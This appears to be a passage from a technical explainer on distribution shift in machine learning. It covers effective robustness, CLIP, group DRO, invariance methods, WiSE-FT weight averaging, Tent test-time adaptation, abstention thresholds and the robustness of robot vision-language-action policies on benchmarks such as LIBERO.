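Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar patterns for several other shifts after training more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the original test data. On suitably rescaled axes, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the new ImageNet images, and for 98.4% among 162 models on satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's design, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line, not above it.

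The pattern does not hold for every shift. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The pattern also failed to hold for some kinds of image noise, which fits the differences D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of one model.

Where the line does hold, a better score on shifted data may only mean that the model is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

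ρ = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts.

For example, ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old images. The line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new ones, and the model scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is only 0.3 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Methods that protected models against artificial changes, such as added noise, often gave little or no protection against natural ones. Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but it was unreliable. Two models trained on the same 300 million images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points.

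### CLIP and the importance of diverse data

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, brought a much larger gain in 2021. It has one network for images and another for text, and training makes their representations more similar for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest match. It can therefore classify images into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet, which is called zero-shot classification.

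In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP with models trained on ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy for CLIP and EfficientNet-L2, one of the strongest earlier models.

| Test set | EfficientNet-L2 | CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 88.3 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2, the 2019 retest | 80.2 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-A, images that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 84.9 | 77.2 |
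| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 68.5 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 74.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, black-and-white sketches | 47.6 | 60.2 |

The trend line from the 2019 retest predicts that a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet will score 64.4% on the new images. CLIP had that ImageNet accuracy but scored 70.1% on the new images. The 5.7-point difference between its actual and predicted scores is its effective robustness. Across the natural shifts tested, CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%.

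ImageNet-A is a set of images chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. CLIP classified more than three quarters of them correctly, although it was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet. This shows that newer models had overcome a specific failure of older ones.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which might have explained its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes separately. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. The relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images was about the same for both, so learning from language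 had not made the first model more robust. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) notes that CLIP models trained on these captions typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on shifted images, and that fine-tuning a robust CLIP model on ImageNet reduces its robustness.

A second experiment kept the diverse images, about 15 million photographs from Flickr, but removed most of the language. One model learned first from the images alone and then from category labels. A simple search for category names in the captions had provided labels for 11% of the images. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted images. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness. Neither the wording of the prompts nor the type of loss function explained CLIP's robustness. Language helped mainly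 by making it possible to train on varied images without labelling each one by hand.

CLIP's robustness also had limits. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than comparable standard models except on natural shifts. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CLIP scored 88%, while a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels scored 92.5%. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling these digits. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's internal representations of the digits reached 99.2%, so the representations contained the necessary information, but CLIP could not use it without labelled examples. The researchers concluded that CLIP does little to fix models' underlying weakness on unfamiliar data, and relies on training data so varied that most inputs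 will be familiar.

### Shifts that language models meet

Large language models rely on the same strategy, with far more text. Their inputs can still differ in many ways from their training data and from the tests they passed. Zhao describes a language benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats and scoring rules, any of which can differ in use.

Facts that change over time are a case of concept shift, so training on more old text cannot solve the problem. A developer can supply the new fact in the model's input, but the model then has to stop relying on the old one, which agents in Continual Learning Bench often failed to do.

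Long inputs can be out-of-distribution even when each part is familiar. *No Reset* found that training a model on tasks that followed a long record of earlier work cut its disadvantage in long sessions from 20.2 points to 6.0. Training on the same tasks one at a time did not help, so the model apparently lacked experience with long histories more than skill at the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy when they kept a very long raw history, though newer models may do better.

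Work over many turns is also difficult because the model's earlier outputs become part of its input, so an early mistake can lead to situations that are rare in the training data. Zhao points out that the distribution of inputs depends partly on the model, since users adapt their prompts to its answers. Some recent models have largely overcome this problem in agent work of moderate length, as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did in the *No Reset* sessions when older material was summarised. However, these sessions consisted of separate tasks and did not test conversations in which a person gradually explains or revises a single request.

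Rewording a problem or changing its details can show whether a model relies on shortcuts. Rewording leaves the right answer unchanged, so a wrong answer suggests that the model depended on the original phrasing. Changing a number or condition changes the right answer, but a model that recognises the problem without working through it may repeat the old answer.

D'Amour and colleagues found that chance could affect how much BERT, an early language model, relied on shortcuts. They pretrained five copies with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times, and the resulting models differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. Later training can also narrow a reasoning model's abilities. In self-distillation experiments by Kim and colleagues, gains on the training questions did not carry over to unseen problems.

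### What a web-scale training set leaves out

Researchers know which images an ImageNet model was trained on, so they can construct a test that differs from them. When a model is trained on much of the web, they often cannot tell whether a test is out-of-distribution. For example, Radford and colleagues suggest that CLIP did well on artistic renditions because its training data contained a lot of creative content. Such images were unusual for an ImageNet model but may have been common in CLIP's training data.

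Developers can search their training data for copies of test questions or images. Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets and compared CLIP's accuracy on all the images with its accuracy on those without a close match in the training data. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the duplicates raised accuracy on any one dataset by an estimated 0.6 percentage points at most. But the researchers could not check how many duplicates the detector had missed among 400 million images. Outsiders could not repeat the search because OpenAI did not release the data, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out.

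A test may contain nothing unfamiliar to a model even if copies of test images in the training data raise the model's score only slightly. A photograph can be new while the training set contains thousands of similar ones. Creating the test after the training data was collected, as happened with ObjectNet and CLIP, rules out exact copies but not similar images.

Memorised questions can also make a model look less robust than it is. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, and the model answers all of those correctly and scores 90% overall. Its accuracy on the other questions is (90 − 40) / 60 = 83%. If it also scores 83% on a new set of equally difficult questions, the seven-point drop comes entirely from the loss of memorised answers. An outside tester without access to the training data could easily mistake that drop for a failure under distribution shift.

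## Methods for keeping accuracy when data shift

Developers can counter distribution shift before deploying a model, while fine-tuning it, or while it is running. Each method relies on its own assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

### Broader data and augmentation

The most direct remedy is to train the model on data from the conditions it will meet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that a CLIP model trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions than one trained on an equally large set that included them. The gap stayed about the same as the datasets grew, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. This remedy requires the developer to anticipate the new conditions and find data that covers them.

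Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as images with random crops, flips or colour changes, and keeps their labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as a way of removing features. If some photographs of cows are grey, a green background becomes a less reliable clue, and the model relies more on other features such as the animal's shape. Augmentation assumes that the alteration resembles the coming shift and leaves the right answer unchanged. Grey images would not stop a model from using the texture of grass, and they would make it harder for a model to learn to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

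### Training for the worst group

Instead of the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group of examples currently has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted it to large networks. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g for a model with weights θ, the objective is

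min_θ max_g L_g(θ) = min_θ max_q Σ q_g L_g(θ).

The numbers q_g are the shares of a mixture of groups, so they are never negative and add up to one. The two forms are equal because the worst possible mixture consists entirely of the worst group. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low loss on every mixture of the groups.

In the earlier cow example, the model missed 2% of the cows on grass and 60% of those on sand, which made up 5% of the training images. Suppose a second model misses 8% and 12%. If we use error rates in place of the loss, the average training error is 4.9% for the first model and 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 12 = 8.2% for the second. Ordinary training minimizes this average, so it selects the first model. Group DRO minimizes the error on the worst group, so it selects the second, whose worst error is 12% rather than 60%. If half the images in use showed sand, the second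 model's error would be 10%, compared with 31% for the first.

The training algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the loss on each group in the current batch.
2. Multiply each q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.
3. Update the model's weights to lower Σ q_g L_g.

If the loss is 0.02 on grass and 0.60 on sand, and η = 1, the weight of the sand group rises from 0.50 to 0.64. If the model later becomes worse on grass than on sand, weight shifts back toward the grass group. Importance weights, in contrast, stay fixed throughout training.

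Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show them on land. In CelebA, a hair-colour classifier can use gender as a shortcut. In MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Reweighted" means that every group appeared equally often in training.

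| Dataset | Ordinary, worst group | Reweighted, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Ordinary, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

These gains required strong regularisation or early stopping. With standard settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training. As with importance weighting, a large network can bring the loss on all groups close to zero, so reweighting them has little effect.

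Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares it with methods that need fewer labels. One of them, MAPLE, uses group labels only in the validation data. It reached 91.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, but its 72.7% on MultiNLI was five points below group DRO. In small-scale tests, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than retraining only the last layer, but in one test group DRO lowered the model's confidence and its accuracy on the majority groups.

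The method assumes that the data in use will be some mixture of the training groups. If the training images show cows only on grass and sand, the method does not guarantee accuracy on cows in snow. Groups can be based on difficulty as well as on backgrounds or demographics. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts a language model's training questions by difficulty, so that easy or common ones do not dominate.

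### Features that hold in every environment

Invariance methods are designed to keep a model accurate in environments missing from its training data. They need training data from several known environments, such as different hospitals or camera sites, to find features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. For example, suppose grass appears in 95% of cow photographs from one region but only 70% from another. The best weight for grass as a clue then differs between the regions, but the best weight for the animal's shape may stay the same. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns an internal representation for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. CORAL instead makes the mean and covariance of the features match across environments.

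Both approaches assume that what stays constant across the training environments will also hold in the new one. If grass were an equally good clue in every training region, a model trained with an invariance method could still rely on it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare such methods under equal conditions. They trained 45,900 networks with nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each time holding out one environment for testing. Ordinary training on the pooled data averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point. With a larger network, augmentation and careful tuning, ordinary training also beat the best results published until then.

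Part of the difficulty is that developers must choose a method's settings without data from the new environment. In the Colored MNIST dataset, a digit's colour helps predict its label, but that relationship changes between environments. When settings were chosen using data from the test environment, invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training reached 58.5%. When they were chosen using only the training environments, IRM reached 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. IRM could find a better solution, but a developer without data from the test environment would have had no way to recognise it.

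Later work has found some gains, though many depend on the pretrained network. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training averaged 59.8% accuracy on four of the datasets, compared with 52.2% for IRM and 61.9% for SAGM, a newer method. Ordinary training also reached 61.9% when a small transformer replaced the older ResNet-50 network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points when the pretrained network stays frozen. In its test that trained the whole network, the new method scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%.

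*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports that leading methods came close to the best achievable accuracy on images that matched the model's pretraining well but struggled on the rest, so they mainly exploited features the model already had. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore all differences between environments could erase useful features.

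*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that ordinary training is not the best choice when the right answer for the same input differs between environments. In that case, a model that also uses information about the environment can do better.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Adapting a pretrained model to a narrower task can make it less robust. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces part of this loss to the output layer. A new task usually needs a new output layer, which starts with random weights. If all the weights train together, the pretrained layers change to compensate for the poor output layer, but these changes mainly affect inputs similar to the training examples.

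The effect appears in a tiny network that computes a feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and multiplies it by an output weight v. The correct output is always 2(x₁ + x₂). Pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, but v starts at 1 and should be 2. Every fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0), whose correct output is 2.

Training only v raises it to 2, which makes the network correct on every input. If all the weights train in small steps, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 2, at about 1.41 each. The weight b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always zero in the training data. The network's output is then correct for (1, 0), but for the unfamiliar input (0, 1) it is 1.41 instead of 2.

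The remedy is to train the output layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then train all the weights. In the example, the error is already zero when the second stage begins, so the features do not change. Kumar and colleagues compared the approaches on six tasks with ten shifted test sets. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| What the researchers trained | Familiar data | Shifted data |
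|---|---:|---:|
| All weights | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training all the weights was still less accurate than training the output layer alone (61.3% versus 67.1%), even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose the learning rate and when to stop training.

The two-stage method assumes the pretrained features are good for both familiar and shifted data. With weaker features, or on test sets collected to closely resemble the training data, full fine-tuning sometimes did better than training the output layer alone.

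### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

A good output layer does not prevent all the damage. CLIP can build one from the names of the categories, and Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started from that layer. Fine-tuning on ImageNet still lowered CLIP's average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the original model, θ₀, with the same weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

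θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁.

A mixing weight α of 0 gives the original model, and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The averaged model takes no more computation to run than either of the two models.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Five shifted test sets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

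The averaged model was better than either of the models it combined, on both kinds of data. One reason is that the two models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the data it handles better. Suppose the original model scores "cow" three points above "camel" for a cow on sand, while the fine-tuned model scores it one point below. In the average of their outputs, "cow" leads by one point. On familiar images, the fine-tuned model is usually more confident, so the average favors its answer.

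Averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs only if fine-tuning changed just a linear output layer. When fine-tuning changes the whole network, weight averaging works because accuracy stays high along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. Researchers do not fully understand why this happens. Accuracy usually does not stay high along the line between two networks trained from different random weights, and their average does no better than chance.

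Tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm that averaging can recover lost abilities, but how much accuracy it sacrifices elsewhere varies. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a large image-text model specialised in one collection of birds. Averaging raised its accuracy on a separate collection from 71.6% to 82.3% and kept its accuracy on the first at about 91%, although this was a single run. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) used a smaller CLIP model. Averaging gave the highest accuracy on shifted data of all the methods compared, at 58.1%, but accuracy on ImageNet was 70.2%, compared with 74.9% for plain fine-tuning.

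WiSE-FT relies on the original model being useful on the shifted data. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found no benefit from WiSE-FT on iWildCam, a wildlife-camera dataset on which the original CLIP does poorly. Wortsman and colleagues had gained 6.2 points with it on the same dataset, so WiSE-FT can help even when the original model is weak.

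Averaging helps less with newer training methods. Adding it to the method in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) raised accuracy on shifted data only from 63.2% to 63.5%. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) adapted a Qwen model to video search with an extra loss that preserves its old behaviour. A single training run with this loss reached the same balance as training without it and averaging afterward, and did not require choosing α.

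Choosing α on the evaluation benchmarks can also inflate the results. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a fashion-search model, reports results on the same benchmarks used to choose α. The bias is probably small because only one number was tuned, but a developer facing an unknown shift would not have those benchmarks to tune on.

### Tent, or adapting during use

Test-time adaptation updates part of a model from the unlabelled inputs it receives. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a method that makes the model's predictions more confident. It measures confidence by entropy,

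H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33.

Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which hold less than 1% of the weights. Such a layer subtracts a mean μ from each feature and divides by a standard deviation σ. It then multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β. For each batch of inputs, Tent does the following:

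1. It runs the model, computing μ and σ from the current batch instead of using the values from training.
2. It outputs the predictions.
3. It computes the entropy of each prediction and averages over the batch.
4. It computes the gradient of this average for every γ and β, and takes a small step that lowers the entropy. All the other weights stay fixed.
5. It uses the new γ and β for the next batch.

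Recomputing the mean μ and standard deviation σ provides much of the benefit. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the entropy step lowered it further to 14.3%. On corrupted ImageNet images, the entropy step cut the error rate from 49.9% to 44.0%.

Tent relies on most of the model's confident predictions staying correct after the shift. When Wang and colleagues took a classifier trained on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, its error rate was 71.3% before Tent was applied and 79.8% after.

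### Collapse on long and unbalanced streams

Predictions can have low entropy and still be wrong. For example, a model that assigns every input to the same class with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Minimizing entropy on confident mistakes moves γ and β toward more mistakes of the same kind, and there are no labels to correct them.

Unbalanced streams make this worse because μ and σ come from the current batch. Suppose a feature is about 10 for cows and 0 for cats. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean and standard deviation are both 5, so cows normalise to +1 and cats to −1. If a camera at a farm gate records only cows, with feature values of 9, 10 and 11, the mean is 10 and the normalised values are about −1.2, 0 and +1.2. The layer has removed the evidence that all three animals are cows, and the entropy step can then make the model more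 confident in the resulting errors.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation on streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually replaced another, such as fog changing to rain. The table shows a ResNet-50's average accuracy (%) at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
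| New μ and σ only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| EATA, selective updates | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb, selective updates with resets | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Shorter tests had shown no sign of this collapse. EATA without its penalty on weight changes scored 43.8% on a stream a tenth as long, but 1.1% on the medium level of the long stream.

EATA does not update on inputs whose predictions have high entropy. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that learning from such inputs can hurt performance. With 1,000 classes, the cutoff is 2.76 and the maximum entropy is 6.91. EATA also skips inputs whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, which keeps a common class from dominating the updates, and it uses a penalty to keep the weights near their original values. Selective updating relies on low-entropy predictions being mostly right, so it cannot filter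 out confident mistakes.

RDumb uses the same two filters as EATA and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches. With a vision transformer on the medium level, accuracy was 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb. Resets help only if the model can adapt usefully before serious damage builds up. They also discard what the model has learned, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that accuracy drops sharply after each reset. The best reset interval probably differs from stream to stream.

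### Test-time adaptation of image-text models

Tent-style methods suit large image-text models such as CLIP less well because they ignore the model's text half, as *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) describes two main alternatives. Prompt-based methods adjust the numerical representation of the text prompt until the model gives consistent predictions for altered copies of an image, but this is slow. Cache-based methods store features of earlier test images and use them to refine later predictions. They are faster and usually more accurate, but they assume that earlier images resemble later ones.

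*The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested 15 methods on 15 datasets with CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. Besides accuracy, it measured how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy and how well they detected unfamiliar inputs. Newer methods improved little on the early ones and combined poorly with fine-tuning, and higher accuracy often came with less trustworthy predictions.

### Detection and abstention

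A system can also decline to answer when an input looks unfamiliar, for example by passing the input to a person. This requires a score for unfamiliarity and a threshold above which the system abstains. One simple score is the entropy of the model's prediction. Wang and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions were more often right, and that average entropy rose with the severity of image corruption. Developers can therefore treat a rising average as a sign of a possible shift before any labels are available.

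To set the threshold, a developer can compute the score on familiar examples held out of training and choose a value that only 5% of them exceed, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Suppose that 100 of the next 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and that the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which is 495, so 86% of its 575 alarms are false. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 19 hours to review them all. A stricter threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, or 99 false alarms, but miss 50 unfamiliar inputs instead of 20.

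The right threshold depends on the costs of an error and a review. If a mistake costs $50 and a review costs $2, abstaining saves money on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 4%. But this rule only works with accurate probabilities, and a model's confidence may no longer match its accuracy after a shift. Tent makes entropy less useful as a warning because it lowers the entropy of wrong predictions as well as right ones.

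Detection can catch an error only if the input gets an unusual score. It can miss errors caused by shortcuts, because the model may confidently answer "cow" for a cat on grass. It can also miss errors caused by concept shift, because an input such as the earlier question about Lionel Messi's team looks the same after the right answer has changed.

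## Why robots meet unfamiliar conditions, and how their models fail

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns camera views and an instruction into movements. A VLA is built on a pretrained image-and-text model, which gives it broad knowledge of objects and words, but it learns how to move from much less data. Each movement also changes what the cameras record next, so a robot's own mistakes can lead it into conditions its training did not cover.

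### From camera image to movement

A typical VLA is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, combined an image-and-text model of three billion parameters with an "action expert", a further 300 million weights that produce movements. The model works in a loop:

1. Two or three cameras take pictures, and an image encoder converts them into the same kind of internal representation that the model uses for words.
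2. The model processes the pictures together with the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints.
3. The action expert starts from 50 random actions and refines them in ten steps into a short sequence of movements, known as an action chunk.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the cameras take new pictures.

At the top rate of 50 actions per second, a full chunk lasts one second.

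The refinement method is flow matching. During training, the developer mixes demonstrated actions with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the action. For example, if the random starting value for one joint is 0.2 and the right value is 0.8, the direction is 0.6, and ten steps of 0.1 × 0.6 move the value from 0.2 to 0.8. Some other VLAs, such as OpenVLA, represent movements as tokens and generate them like text. In both designs, most of the training is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

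These demonstrations are scarce because someone usually has to operate a robot to record them, whereas web text already existed. π0 trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which Black and colleagues described as by far the largest amount in any robot-learning experiment at the time. At 50 actions per second, that would be 1.8 billion actions, most of them almost identical to the one before, while large language models train on trillions of tokens. Developers often have fewer than 100 demonstrations for a new task, according to *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

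Data from other sources can fill part of the gap. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and captioned images from the web. The resulting policy could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes.

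### How small errors compound

A robot's mistakes affect its next input, unlike an image classifier's. If a robot stops its gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the next picture shows a position that may not appear in any demonstration, which makes another mistake more likely. Skilled demonstrators rarely make such mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

Suppose a policy is trained to imitate a demonstrator. Let ε be its chance of a mistake per step in the situations that the demonstrator would meet, and T the number of steps. Ross and Bagnell showed that if each step costs at most 1, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the extra cost does grow with the square of T in some problems.

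A policy with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step completes 100 steps without one only 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, it makes one mistake on average over the 100 steps. If the first mistake leads to situations in which every later action is also wrong, it makes 37 mistakes on average. In that case, the average for a ten-step task is 0.53, so a task ten times as long has about 70 times as many mistakes. With smaller error rates, the ratio approaches 92, close to the square of ten.

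The quadratic bound describes the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the error grows at most in proportion to task length if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, a single policy covers all steps, and training uses the logarithmic loss common in language models. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.

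Robots may not benefit fully from this result, because their movements vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that imitation error can then grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that look easy to control. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent this.

Action chunks can also limit how much error builds up. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that long enough chunks keep the error from growing with task length if the physical system is stable. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to the use of older pictures. A policy chooses the later actions in a chunk from a picture taken before the chunk began, when less error had built up and the scene was closer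 to the training data. However, the robot cannot respond to anything new until the chunk ends.

### What changes around a robot

Conditions can also change without any mistake by the robot. Daylight fades, a kitchen's owner buys new mugs, someone knocks a camera, or a joint wears and no longer moves quite as far as before. A developer may also want to use the policy on a robot with a different number of arms or joints.

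Some of these changes are harder to handle than others. New lighting is a covariate shift, because the picture changes but the right movement stays the same. A worn joint or a new body causes concept shift, because the same picture now requires a different command. Moving a camera can also cause concept shift, because the same position in the picture may now correspond to a different place on the table.

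Sometimes a degraded image no longer contains enough information to recognize an object. In *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions*, Alam (2026) digitally darkened and blurred underwater images and added murk. At the most severe level of degradation, object recognition accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 46% with images alone and 62% with images and sonar. The study was preliminary and the damage was artificial, but it shows why a second kind of sensor can help where a better image model might not.

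In March 2018, before VLAs existed, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her kept changing, and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. The board named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause, so the unfamiliar situation was only part of the explanation.

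Simulated practice is cheap and safe, but it causes a further shift because simulators only approximate friction, contact between objects and the look of real surfaces. A policy can learn to rely on details that are true only in the simulator. Tests in simulation have the same weakness, because a simulated change may differ from the real change it is meant to represent. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) tested changes in scene layout both in simulation and in the real world. The simulated clutter left the target visible, but the real clutter partly hid it, and the two versions required changes in different parts of the model.

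### Benchmarks that exposed memorised movements

LIBERO is a simulator with 130 tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, and researchers usually report results on 40 of them. It has become the most common benchmark for vision-language-action models (VLAs), and many now score above 95%. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the usual test repeats the training tasks, with the same objects and instructions and only slightly different starting positions.

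Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Policies that had scored above 90% dropped to zero under some of these changes. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero when an object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and the rate for π0.5 fell to zero at about 0.4.

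In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, one at a time. The table shows success rates in per cent for six of the models and five of the changes. "Start pose" is the robot arm's initial position, and "layout" means the researchers moved the target or added other objects.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Start pose | Wording | Lighting | Layout |
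|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

A camera on the robot's wrist helped because it moves with the gripper and its view stays much the same when someone moves the main camera or changes the lights.

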